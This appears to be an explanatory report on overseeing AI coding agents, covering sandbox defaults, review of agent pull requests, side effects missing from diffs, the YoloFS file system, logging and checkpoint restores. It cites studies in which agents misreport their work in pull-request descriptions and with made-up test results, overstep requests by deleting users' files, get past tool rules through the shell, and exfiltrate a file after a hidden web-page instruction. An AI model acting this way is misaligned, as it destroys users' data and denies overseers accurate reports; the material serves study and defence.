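| Cursor (Auto-review) | On where the command can work inside it | Nearly 100 listed domains | The agent can rerun the command outside the sandbox after a classifier reviews it |
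| GitHub Copilot | Off | Whole internet, but not the local network | The user can grant access to more locations |
| Zed | On | None | The user can allow a host or folder, or let the command run without the sandbox |

The risk from the access listed in the network column depends on what a command can read. GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* describes a boundary that leaves the internet open but keeps most of the user's home folder unreadable. Claude Code does roughly the opposite. Cursor's defaults let the agent read files outside the project and reach a long list of domains, including github.com and Google's APIs, some of which accept uploads. On paper this looks like the weakest combination for preventing data theft, although Cursor protects some sensitive files. Since October 2026, Cursor users have been able to require approval for reads outside the project.

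The tools also differ in whether sandboxed commands can write to the folder where Git keeps the project's history. Zed and Codex block this, Copilot allows it, and Claude Code protects only certain files there. Write access lets an agent save its work in Git, but the agent could also damage the copies a developer would restore from.

By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if it can't start one, for example because a required package is missing. Other developers handle this failure more safely. Kilo's *Sandboxing* states that the agent won't run the affected tool. The command-line version of Devin, Cognition's coding agent, won't start.

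Several tools offer to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox, because some ordinary programs don't work inside it. The container program Docker, for example, doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox. The tool then returns to per-action approval, and an approved command runs with the user's full access. Zed users can grant this permission once, for the current conversation, or permanently.

When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude Code can retry it outside the sandbox, and a rule that lets the command run without a prompt also approves the retry. In Manual mode, a user with a common rule that allows any Python or Node program could turn on the sandbox and still see no prompt when a blocked script runs again with full access. Administrators and users can disable the retry, but tools that are incompatible with the sandbox then fail unless someone lists them as exceptions.

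### Repairs inside the boundary, and the way out

A sandbox makes correction easier by narrowing the search for damage. If the sandbox worked, a developer doesn't have to check the files that the agent couldn't write to. But it doesn't restore anything inside the boundary. If the agent deletes a file in its workspace, the developer can recover it only from a copy saved where the agent couldn't reach it.

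The agent's work also has to leave the sandbox to be useful. A developer will eventually run the edited billing code on another machine with access to real customers, where the sandbox's limits won't apply. Other tasks need a network connection while the agent is working. Without one, the agent can fix the double charge and draft a list of refunds, but it can't issue the refunds. If the company opens a connection to the payment service, the sandbox will let through incorrect refunds as well as correct ones.

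A sandbox can tightly limit what a coding agent sends out. The web version of Claude Code runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers, and a proxy outside the sandbox holds the user's GitHub login. Before adding the login, the proxy checks, among other things, that the agent is sending changes only to the branch set up for the task. A bad change can stay on that branch until someone reviews it, but a payment or an email takes effect when the agent sends it.

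## Background coding agents that hand in a pull request

A background coding agent works on a remote machine while the person who gave it the task does something else. It edits a separate copy of the code, and the main version stays the same until a person merges the edits. Programmers already reviewed one another's work this way, so agents fit into an existing routine. But that routine depends on reviewers having time to read the changes, and agents can write code much faster than people can read it.

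### One task from assignment to merge

Suppose an employee assigns the double-charging bug to Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's background agent. Only people with permission to change the repository can start the agent, and GitHub doesn't pass it comments from anyone else, so a stranger can't give it instructions in a public comment.

The agent works on a temporary machine where it can read and edit the code and run tests, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*. Unlike Copilot's local sandbox, this machine has a firewall that limits internet access, by default mostly to sites that supply software packages. If the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it, information that the code changes alone wouldn't show. GitHub cautions that the firewall doesn't cover connected tool servers or the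 setup steps a company has configured, and that a sophisticated attack might get past it.

The agent can push its work to only one branch, usually a new one created for the task. Before it finishes, it scans the new code for security flaws and exposed passwords, checks any new packages against a database of known vulnerabilities, and runs Copilot's code review on the changes. It tries to fix any problems these checks find.

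The agent can then open a draft pull request, or users can first inspect the diff on the branch, ask for changes, and create the pull request when satisfied. Each commit names the person who requested the work and links to a log of the session. A reviewer can request changes by mentioning the agent in a comment, and the agent continues working on the same branch.

Several steps require a person:

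- The agent can't mark its draft as ready for review, approve it or merge it.
- By default, it can't start the project's own automated workflows on the pull request. Someone with write access has to click a button first. This is a useful precaution because such workflows run the agent's code, sometimes with access to passwords, but a company can switch it off.
- The employee who requested the work can't approve the pull request. If the project requires an approval, a second person must give it. If it doesn't, the same employee can presumably assign the task and merge the result without anyone else reading it.

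This arrangement suits code well because a diff, unlike the text of a command, shows what happened to the files. It includes every edit in the proposed change, even one made by a script that the agent wrote and ran. If the agent tried four fixes and abandoned three, the reviewer has to read only the last. If that fix is wrong, someone closes the pull request and the company loses little besides the agent's work. But the diff covers only the project's files, and the agent may have affected other systems during the run.

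### What agents hand in

Most of the large studies use one dataset, which Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) describe in *AIDev*. The dataset contains 932,791 pull requests from five agents, including Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, across 116,211 GitHub repositories. It ends on 1 August 2025, so the studies cover agents that are now more than a year old.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged agent pull requests with 5,081 merged human ones. The agents' changes were typically smaller. The biggest differences were in the number of commits (saved steps), files touched and lines deleted, while the difference in lines added was small. The commit figures are hard to interpret because the paper describes human pull requests as having more commits, but its totals average about 18 per agent pull request and 5 per human one. A few enormous agent pull requests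 might explain the discrepancy.

Pull-request descriptions matter because reviewers often read them before the code. Ogenrwot and Businge found that agents' descriptions resembled the code changes slightly more closely than people's. But they measured similarity of wording and topic, not accuracy, and a description can be on topic and still claim a test that doesn't exist.

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) checks more directly whether descriptions match the code. The researchers scored 23,247 agent pull requests on whether the description's length suited the size of the change, whether the types of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its language fitted the kind of task. They found high inconsistency in 406 (1.7%). This is probably an underestimate, because the method missed about 45% of the clearly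 misleading descriptions among 600 pull requests that two of the researchers also labelled by hand. About a quarter of the descriptions it flagged in that sample were false alarms.

They also sorted 432 partly or wholly misleading descriptions by type. Of these, 45.4% described changes that the agent hadn't made, and 22.0% left out significant changes. Pull requests with omissions seem more dangerous to merge, because a reviewer who looks for a described change will notice that it's missing but has no reason to look for one that isn't mentioned.

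Copilot had the highest rate of inconsistency, at 8.7%, compared with 0.8% for Codex. Some of Copilot's cases may have been unfinished drafts rather than deceptive finished work. Reviewers accepted only 3.4% of them. Gong and colleagues advise checking for empty diffs and "work in progress" labels.

Across all agents, reviewers accepted 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the rest. The highly inconsistent ones that were merged took an average of 55.8 hours, 3.5 times the 16.0 hours for the others. Only 115 highly inconsistent pull requests were merged, and a few very slow ones have a large effect on the average. The paper's breakdown by agent covers 112 of the 115, and these average about 34 hours, against 13 for the others. The slowdown was statistically significant only for Codex. Reviewers seem to reject many misleading pull requests, but the study can't show whether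 they noticed the misleading part or just disliked the code.

### How much review the changes get

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) added human pull requests from the same projects and periods to the AIDev data. It separated pull requests that a bot account opened from those that a person opened with an agent's help. The table covers only merged pull requests, with merge times averaged across the paper's groups of contributors.

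| Who opened it | Merged pull requests | No comment or review from another person | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bot account | 4,751 | 1.7% | 2.4 days |
| A person working with an agent | 19,263 | 79.0% | 0.4 days |
| A person, with no agent identified | 140,042 | 19.8% | 3.1 days |

Despite the 79% figure, the person who opened the pull request may have read the code carefully first, and GitHub wouldn't necessarily have a record of that. But if an agent wrote the code, that person is at best its first human reader, whereas a reviewer of handwritten code gives a second opinion on code its author already knows.

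Among people who worked with an agent, those who had no earlier code in the project got the least review. About 87% of their merged pull requests had no outside comment or review, and merging took about four hours on average. Without an agent, newcomers got more reviews than established contributors. Gao and colleagues suspect that people gave agents the easy jobs, but didn't test this. Some apparent newcomers may also have been regular contributors using a second username.

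Nearly all merged pull requests from bot accounts got a human response. When an agent submits work under its own name, it may be more obvious that somebody needs to check the work. The difference could also come from the products and projects involved, and some of the comments were probably further instructions to the agent.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than human ones, but those from four of the five agents got more comments. The two studies may differ because Codex produced about 72% of the pull requests in Gong and colleagues' sample and got significantly fewer comments than the other agents. A pooled average therefore mostly reflects how people treat Codex's work.

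Among pull requests that weren't highly inconsistent, reviewers accepted 87.2% of Codex's and 59.4% of Copilot's. Merging took an average of 5.7 hours for Codex and 70.2 hours for Copilot. These differences are weak evidence that Codex wrote better code, because people may have given it simpler and better-defined tasks. Some may also have checked its work before opening a pull request, which would have kept bad attempts out of the data.

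In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's attributes were the main predictors of whether a change was merged, for both human and agent work. Relying on a colleague's track record makes sense when the colleague wrote the code, but less so if an agent wrote it and the colleague only skimmed it.

The review gap looks smaller in organisations that work on AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 of them. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people account for it.

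### A company that doubled its pull requests

The best evidence on review capacity comes from a single software company, whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company between January 2024 and April 2026.

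| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automatic AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Median size | 35 lines | 61 lines |

Output per developer rose 2.09-fold, but AI may not account for all of the increase, because developers chose when to adopt the tools. The researchers' main estimate of AI's effect is a 1.46-fold increase. The added load on reviewers is clearer. The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load about doubled.

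The median reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without a comment roughly doubled. A reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to say, but if reviewers had read all the additional pull requests carefully, they would probably have commented on more of them. The company also began to approve some changes automatically.

Pull requests that received a written human review did not merge any faster. In 2026 the slowest tenth of them took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge, up from about 63 hours before the increase. The company kept up by letting more changes skip human review.

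The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call "essentially flat", but the share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. Because output also doubled, each developer went from roughly two unmerged pull requests a month to between six and seven. Reviewers may have been rejecting more, or developers may have been abandoning more attempts because the agent could easily make another. Abandoning attempts would be a reasonable way to use a system where little is lost by discarding work.

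The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If half the company's new code had been breaking things in obvious ways, developers would have had to undo much more of it. But it's weak evidence that the remaining review was catching what it should, for several reasons:

- Someone has to notice a problem before reverting it. If the billing agent's fix ends the double charges but makes some invoices a cent too low, the error could remain for months. With fewer people reading the code, some problems may also take longer to find.
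- Developers often repair a bad change with another change instead of reverting it. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times in the researchers' model, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They couldn't tell how many of these fixed old bugs and how many fixed new ones. Authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, once the researchers allowed for how often each normally occurs.
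- The measure counts pull requests that undo something, without linking them to the changes they undo. It therefore can't show whether developers reverted AI-written code more often than other code.
- A stable percentage of a larger total is a larger number. The model puts the rise in reverts per developer at 1.4 times, and each one may mean that a faulty change had already reached users.

He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. They also chose an unusually favourable company, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. Other companies might therefore get less extra output, but they wouldn't necessarily have less trouble with review.

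### One large decision or many small ones

Defenders of pull-request review can reply that people make better decisions when they have fewer to make. Someone who reviews three finished changes in a day can see what each is for, run the tests and ask questions, while someone who answers 50 prompts sees only fragments. Claude Code users do reject 39% of its plans, and careful review of finished code can catch many errors. Formal inspections in the 1970s caught up to 80% of errors before testing in some cases, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026). Those inspections required much more than clicking "approve", including trained moderators, assigned roles and meetings.

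But combining many decisions into one doesn't reduce how much there is to check. A long diff may contain hundreds of small choices, and approving it approves all of them. Kamalı and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the reviewer's workload and the size and complexity of a change affected review quality. Reviewers at He and colleagues' company had more pull requests to review, and larger ones. Pull requests of at least 500 lines grew from 10% to 14% of an average developer's output, while those of 10 lines or fewer shrank from 31% to 22%.

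None of the studies of agent-written pull requests described here planted dangerous changes and counted how many the reviewers caught, so we can't compare reviewers' performance with the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. A reviewer with a short diff and enough time would probably do much better, because the effects on the code are visible and nobody is waiting for a click, but a reviewer with a 500-line diff and a long queue might not.

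### Tools for reviewers

A visual summary of a change can help the reviewer. *Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that maps the program after each edit by an agent and highlights the parts and connections the agent added, altered or removed. The reviewer can start with the whole system and zoom in on individual components. With the billing bug, the map could quickly show that the agent had also changed the login system.

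Twelve developers used Rasoi on their own projects for a week. It helped them see whether changes stayed within the scope of the request and notice unexpected restructuring. The study was small and exploratory, and a tool that helps developers feel confident in their own judgement doesn't necessarily help them find more bugs. The map also leaves out minor details to stay readable, so it probably wouldn't reveal a rounding error inside a component that the agent was supposed to change.

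Automatic reviewers can read every line without getting tired, but the evidence that they improve human review is mixed. Kamalı and colleagues cite research in which reviewers with AI assistance found more of the minor problems but no more of the severe ones. Many small comments might even distract people from a serious flaw.

*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examined how quickly pull requests merged after a review by Copilot. Human-written pull requests that Copilot had reviewed merged at a rate about 4% higher at any given time than pull requests it hadn't reviewed, while bot-written ones merged at a rate 21.5% lower. The slower merging could mean that Copilot found real problems in the bots' code, or that the bots' code was worse to begin with. Merge speed doesn't show which explanation is right or how many bugs got through.

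An automatic reviewer is most useful if it frees people to read the changes that matter most. He et al. recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests can skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. For example, a company could let software approve a spelling correction in its documentation but require a person to read every change to its billing code.

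## What happens during a run and never appears in the diff

While working on the billing fix, the agent may have installed packages, run tests and contacted other computers. All of these actions can have effects that don't appear in the pull request.

### What a diff leaves out

A diff compares two versions of the files that Git tracks. It doesn't cover files outside the project, or files that the developer has told Git to ignore, which often hold passwords. It also compares only the beginning with the end. If a command reads a file, or creates one and then deletes it, the diff is empty. A coding agent can therefore do a lot without altering a tracked file:

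- Installing a package or building a program can run scripts that strangers wrote. A script might alter the terminal's startup file, for example. The diff shows at most a new entry in the project's list of packages.
- Commands can change or delete files elsewhere on the computer, such as personal documents or the settings of other programs.
- A command can read stored passwords and keys. Reading changes nothing, so no comparison of files would reveal it.
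- Developers often share a test database. The diff may include a script that alters the database, but it doesn't show whether the agent ran it.
- With suitable credentials, an agent can start servers, delete storage or change who has access to a cloud account. A server that it started for a test costs money until somebody turns it off.
- A network request can upload a file or post a comment, and the result is then on someone else's system.
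- Pushing a branch to a shared repository can start automated jobs that run the new code, publish a package or deploy the program. These jobs may finish before anyone opens the pull request, and closing it doesn't undo them.

If the agent runs on a temporary machine, as background agents usually do, unwanted packages and settings disappear when the machine is deleted. Changes to shared databases, cloud accounts and other people's systems remain, and any leaked password is still exposed.

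In tests, agents often make changes to the machine that the task doesn't need. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to run or test a single function, then used a language model to check the logs for unnecessary changes, such as extra packages. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 made such changes in 28% of these runs but failed the task in only 0.5%. The highest rate was 53%, for the open-source agent OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Many of these changes were probably harmless, and the models date from 2025, but a test that checked only whether the agent finished its task would have missed all of them.

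### 290 public reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files, with side effects that had done damage or could have. ("YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent run without approval.) The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. GitHub issues account for 205 of them, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The reports cover 13 tools, with 97 about Claude Code and 61 about Codex. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels.

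In 158 reports somebody had suffered confirmed harm, and another 49 demonstrated an attack. The other 83 described a flaw without showing any harm from it. The figures on impact come from the first 207, and each leaves out reports that didn't contain the relevant information:

- 42% involved harm outside the project, to system files, personal files or secrets.
- In 68%, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it recognised the damage and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account of what had happened, such as made-up test results.
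- 40% were unrecoverable, including 17% in which the user got part of the data back. Another 29% took considerable effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair, for example with Git.

In one report, Claude Cowork copied iCloud documents, but the copies were empty placeholders because the contents hadn't been downloaded. It then deleted the originals, and the user lost 110 legal documents. No code reviewer would have seen this, and the folder had no Git history to restore from.

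The reports don't give a rate per run, since nobody knows how many uneventful sessions took place over the same two years. They probably overstate how bad a typical mistake is, because someone who loses a year's work is more likely to write about it than someone who restores a file in ten seconds. They also undercount harm that nobody notices. Users noticed the damage immediately in 83% of the reports where this was known, but a user who never notices a stolen key doesn't file a report. The 8% of cases in which the victim stayed unaware came from security researchers and typically involved stolen credentials.

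Benchmarks can give rates, though only for their own tasks. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless requests in situations likely to lead them to do more than was asked. In one, the user asked for a tidy-up of a folder that contained the only copy of the production passwords, and Claude Code deleted every file in it. With permission checks off, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI went beyond the request in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the tool and model. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. *SNARE* (2026) found unauthorised actions in 19.5% of its harmless tasks, but it searched for scenarios that provoke them, so the figure isn't an estimate for ordinary work.

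In Qu and colleagues' test, Claude Code never overstepped when the request spelled out what it was allowed to do, but it overstepped in 17.1% of runs on the same tasks when that passage was missing. Instructions appear to be less reliable in real use. In 56 of the 290 reports, the model did not follow an explicit instruction, and in 28 of them the instruction had dropped out of the agent's context during a long session.

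### What the reports show about approval

In 80 of the 290 reports (28%), the user had let everything run without prompts. About a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, so such sessions may be no more common among the reports than in ordinary use, and the count doesn't show that automatic approval is more dangerous than answering prompts. The comparison is rough because the reports cover many tools and include flaws that harmed nobody.

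In another 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. In one case, Codex displayed only the first of several commands joined together, so the user could not read the rest. Reading the prompt more carefully would not have helped these users much, unlike the testers in Anthropic's study, who saw the dangerous command they were approving.

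Automatic rules have a similar weakness when applied to commands. In 77 reports, the agent or an attacker got around a rule on a built-in tool by using the shell, for instance to print a password file that the file-reading tool was blocked from opening. In 52, a filter checked the text of a command but failed to detect what the command would do. A filter that blocks the usual delete command must also cover every other program that can delete a file.

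Narrower tools don't fully solve this either. When Do and colleagues gave agents tools for precise edits, chosen to suit each task, the average rate of misbehaviour fell by 52% for one agent and 32% for another. But unneeded changes to the machine rose slightly for the first agent, from 6.5% to 7.4% of runs, and fell only from 26.2% to 16.4% for the second. The second agent could still bypass these tools by using the shell.

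### Holding changes until the user commits them

Zhong and colleagues therefore moved the control from the agent to the file system, the part of the operating system through which programs open and change files. Their system, YoloFS, sits between the agent and the computer's real files, so every file operation passes through it, including operations by any script that a command starts.

When a command changes a file, YoloFS writes the new version to a separate store and leaves the original alone until the user commits the change. Later commands read the new version, so the agent can carry on normally. At the end of the session, the user gets a list of everything the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed anywhere on the computer and decides whether to commit those changes, which the agent can't do itself.

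YoloFS also records each change in a journal and, by default, marks a snapshot after every command. The agent receives a summary of what the command did to files and can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. YoloFS restores a snapshot by replaying the journal entries that led to it. It keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can see what went wrong and the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake.

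A review at the end can't undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS pauses the command and asks the user before allowing that kind of access. Suppose the billing agent installs a package whose script tries to read the developer's login key. The prompt names the key file, the program and whether the access is a read or a write. The user can decide for this access only or set a rule for that file or folder that applies to every command. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses the access.

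YoloFS can recover a much wider range of files than Git can, including ignored files and files outside the project. It also makes the project's Git history safer, because an agent that tries to delete the history removes only its own view of it. YoloFS currently runs only on Linux.

### Eleven tasks with hidden damage

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command secretly did damage. For example, a code formatter deleted documentation and a packaging command deleted the source code. Some commands were short scripts that the agent could have read first, while others were compiled programs without source code. The researchers didn't tell the agents to look for damage.

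Without YoloFS, Claude Code and Copilot each let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in one. Gemini CLI let it happen in nine and failed to run the command in the other two. Codex's sandbox interrupted all 11 commands, and Codex then asked whether to run them outside the sandbox. That request again showed the command but not the hidden damage, so it's unclear how many users would have refused.

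With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and restored the earlier state in eight tasks. In the other three it accepted the result, because it took the changes to be part of the job. One deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original. An installation script replaced the project's settings and passwords with default values, and a repair tool reset two settings files. YoloFS still held these changes, so the user could reject them.

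The eight self-corrections are impressive, given that the same agent prevented almost nothing without the summaries. The other three are less reassuring, because no users took part in the study and we don't know whether anyone would have spotted the overwritten password file in the final list. The agent's judgement that the changes were expected might also have made a user less suspicious.

These projects had between 10 and 41 lines of code, so a deleted file was easy to see in the summary. Real work can produce far longer lists. In a separate speed test, the researchers rebuilt the Linux kernel and committed more than 100,000 files at the end. Nobody would read that list line by line, so the user would have the same problem as a reviewer with a very long diff. Grouping the changes, or showing only those outside the folders where a build normally writes, would probably help, but Zhong and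 colleagues didn't test this.

### How many prompts it saved

The other main test used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying, reading or deleting a file. An automatic driver approved every request and chose "don't ask again" where it could. The last two columns leave out tasks that used a link to a file or folder elsewhere.

| Tool | Tasks completed | Prompts per task | Inside the project | Outside the project |
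|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

YoloFS reduced Claude Code's prompts by about half a prompt per task, or roughly 55 over the whole set of tasks. Most of the reduction was inside the project, where YoloFS holds back every change, so no prompt is needed. The number of prompts outside the project hardly fell. Codex prompted just as rarely without YoloFS, but it lets commands change the project's files directly, so there are no held changes to discard if a command does damage.

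The saving might be smaller for today's users, because the version of Claude Code tested asked for approval before running most shell commands, and auto mode has since replaced many of those prompts. The count also leaves out the review at the end of the session, although the reviewer then looks at recorded effects instead of guessing what a command will do.

### What YoloFS can't hold back

YoloFS controls files, but not databases, cloud services or other systems that the agent reaches over a network. If the billing agent's test command deletes rows from a shared test database, discarding the session restores every file on the developer's computer but not the rows. Discarding the session also doesn't undo an upload, a payment or a push that starts a deployment.

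YoloFS can block access to a secret, but it can't undo that access once a program has read the secret. Its prompt is far more informative than a command, but a developer who wants the agent to push its work may still have to let a program read the login key, and the prompt can't show what else the program will do with it. Preventing theft then depends on limiting where the program can connect.

YoloFS protects well against the damage users reported most often, which was from writes (44% of cases) and deletions (39%). The remaining 17% were leaks of secrets, where one wrong answer to a prompt can be irreversible.

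### What a log can add

When nothing held back an agent's effects, someone has to find out afterwards what happened, and the obvious place to start is the tool's own session log. *Soei* (2026), which proposes a way to combine records from several agents, describes these logs as incomplete and specific to each vendor, with formats that change without notice. They may also contain secrets, such as passwords, which can then leak from the log. In one of the 290 reports, Claude Code deleted all the files a user owned in the home folder, and the log didn't include the exact command.

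A session log typically shows that the agent ran an installation command, but not what the package's scripts did. The operating system can record what they did, because it handles every file a program opens, every program it starts and every connection it makes, but its records don't contain the agent's reasons. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that reads the messages between the agent and its model and also records activity in the operating system's kernel. The tool links the two by checking which process started which, what happened shortly after each model response, and whether the same file names or addresses appear in both.

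In one test, a project's instructions led the agent to a web page with a hidden command to send a system file to an attacker. AgentSight, which logs activity at the system level, recorded 521 events, merged them into 37, and passed them to a second model. That model recognised the attack, but AgentSight issued its warning after the agent had sent the file. Recording slowed the agent by only 2.9% on average. The test shows that such a log can capture every step from the misleading instruction to the theft, but it covered a single staged attack, and the paper doesn't report how often the second model raises false alarms.

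Someone still has to read the log and know what should have happened. Zheng and colleagues also recorded six agents working together, and the log still had 3,153 events after merging. An experienced developer would know that a billing fix shouldn't change the terminal's startup file. It's harder to tell whether 400 deleted rows in a test database were part of the test's normal clean-up, because the log records the deletion either way. Do and colleagues used a model to check logs, and it agreed with human reviewers about unnecessary changes to the machine 92.5% of the time. But it had a written description of what each task required, and companies rarely write one for everyday requests.

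A log on the developer's computer can show that a program connected to a cloud service, but you may need the service's own records to find out what changed there. People outside the company who are affected by the change usually can't see the log or the records.

Developers of agents seem to document logging much more often than recovery. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public papers, manuals and other documents about agents. Records of what the agent did were clearly visible in 37 of them, and a means of recovery was clearly visible in only two. The sample wasn't representative, and a company may have recovery procedures that it doesn't publish. Still, Shi and DiFranzo make a fair point that a detailed record can shift the work of checking onto users when it is too late for them to intervene.

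A log is most useful when it leads to a specific repair. If it shows that an installation script read the developer's login key, the company can replace the key without first proving that anyone stole it. If it shows which rows a test deleted, someone can restore them from a backup, provided one exists.

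## Restoring an agent that has already paid

After a crash or a bad mistake, people often want to restore the agent itself to an earlier state, and many products offer this. Restoring a checkpoint can save a lot of work on a long task, but it can also make the agent repeat an action it has already taken on an outside system, such as making a payment.

### Three recovery boundaries

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 systems for saving and restoring agents and sorted them by recovery boundary:

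- Some save the framework's state, meaning the conversation, the intermediate results and the agent's place in the workflow. LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents as a network of steps, saves this after each round of steps. After a restore it runs the later steps again, including their tool calls. It doesn't restore files.
- Some save the workspace. Cline, a coding agent that works inside a code editor, copies the project's files to a hidden Git repository after each file edit or terminal command. The user can restore the files, the task history or both, but not running programs or files elsewhere on the computer.
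- Some save the whole machine. E2B, which provides sandboxes in the cloud, lets developers take a snapshot of a sandbox's files and memory, including its running programs.

A bank's records lie outside all three boundaries.

Claude Code's rewind covers less than Cline's. It creates a checkpoint at each user prompt, but Anthropic's documentation lists several things that a restore leaves out, besides the linked files already mentioned:

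- changes that shell commands made to files
- most edits by subagents, the helper agents that Claude Code can start
- the user's own edits and those from other sessions, unless they happen to affect the same files.

Claude Code also keeps file copies for only the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, and by default deletes them after about 30 days. The biggest gap is in undoing changes made by shell commands. If the agent has changed files only that way since a given prompt, the user can restore the conversation from the rewind menu but not the files.

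Restoring only part of an earlier state can mislead the agent. Suppose the billing agent fixes the invoice code and the tests pass. The user then restores the old files but keeps the conversation, which Cline and Claude Code both allow. The agent's context still includes the passing test results, so the agent might submit the unfixed code as tested.

### Saving the whole machine in milliseconds

A snapshot of the whole machine avoids this mismatch but takes longer. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, ran E2B's software on their own server and found that saving a coding agent's sandbox took about 1.07 seconds and restoring it took 0.42 seconds. That delay hardly matters after a single crash, but it adds up for agents that try many solutions to a problem and go back after each failure. Saving and restoring took up 39–51% of those agents' total time with E2B and a similar system.

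Most of that copying is unnecessary. Between one checkpoint and the next, about 12% of the agent's memory and 0.005% of the file data changed, so DeltaBox saves only the changes. For files, it freezes the layer that holds recent edits and puts an empty layer on top. A rollback switches back to an older set of layers. For memory, it keeps a frozen copy of the agent's process and starts a new process from that copy. Saving takes about 11 milliseconds and restoring about 2. The saves fit into the time the agent spends waiting for its model, so saving and restoring took 1–2% of the total time.

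When the researchers kept every frozen copy, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can limit how many copies it keeps and rebuild other states from saved images in about 9 milliseconds. Unlike a full snapshot, its checkpoints leave out the operating system's kernel and any files outside the project it manages.

At this speed, a coding tool could save a checkpoint before every command, and mistakes inside the sandbox would take very little time to correct. But DeltaBox doesn't undo changes on remote systems. People will probably restore agents more often when restoring is faster, and each restore could repeat an action outside the sandbox.

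### The $500 transfer

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, describe a restore that costs a user $500:

1. The user asks the agent to send $500 to Bob, and the framework saves a checkpoint just before the transfer.
2. The agent makes up a random reference number and sends the request. The bank pays Bob.
3. The agent asks another service to confirm the receipt, gets a malformed reply and crashes.
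4. The framework restores the checkpoint. The agent's context no longer contains the transfer.
5. The agent requests the transfer again, with a new reference number. The bank finds no earlier payment with that number, so it sends another $500.

Both transfers look legitimate in the bank's records because they have different reference numbers. In the paper's version, Bob controls the confirmation service and profits from the crash, but an accidental crash at the same moment would have the same result. Rollback can't recover the money, so the user now needs Bob to send it back as compensation.

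In the notation of Zhai and colleagues, the agent and the world are in the state (*E*₀, *W*₀) before the transfer and (*E*₁, *W*₁) after it. The restore produces (*E*₀, *W*₁), because it returns the agent to its state before the transfer but doesn't reverse the payment. This mismatch never occurred in the original run, even though the framework restored everything in the checkpoint correctly.

Restoring a system's state doesn't take back what the system has already sent out. Computer scientists call this the output commit problem, and Zheng and colleagues cite work on it from as early as 1985. One old remedy is to hold a program's output until the work that produced it has succeeded, much as YoloFS holds file changes. This works poorly for a payment if the agent needs the bank's answer before it can continue.

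Changing whether the agent acts or saves its record first doesn't solve the problem either. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made a payment, sent a message or changed a resource, and interrupted each one between the action and the save. Recovery failed in 90 of the 96 when the agent acted first, because it could repeat an action it had no record of, and in 93 when it saved first, because it skipped an action that the record wrongly showed as done. The researchers interrupted every run at the worst moment, so these figures don't measure how often such failures happen in practice. Skipping a payment seems better than making it twice, provided somebody notices, because the company can still pay Bob late.

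### Why idempotency keys work for ordinary programs

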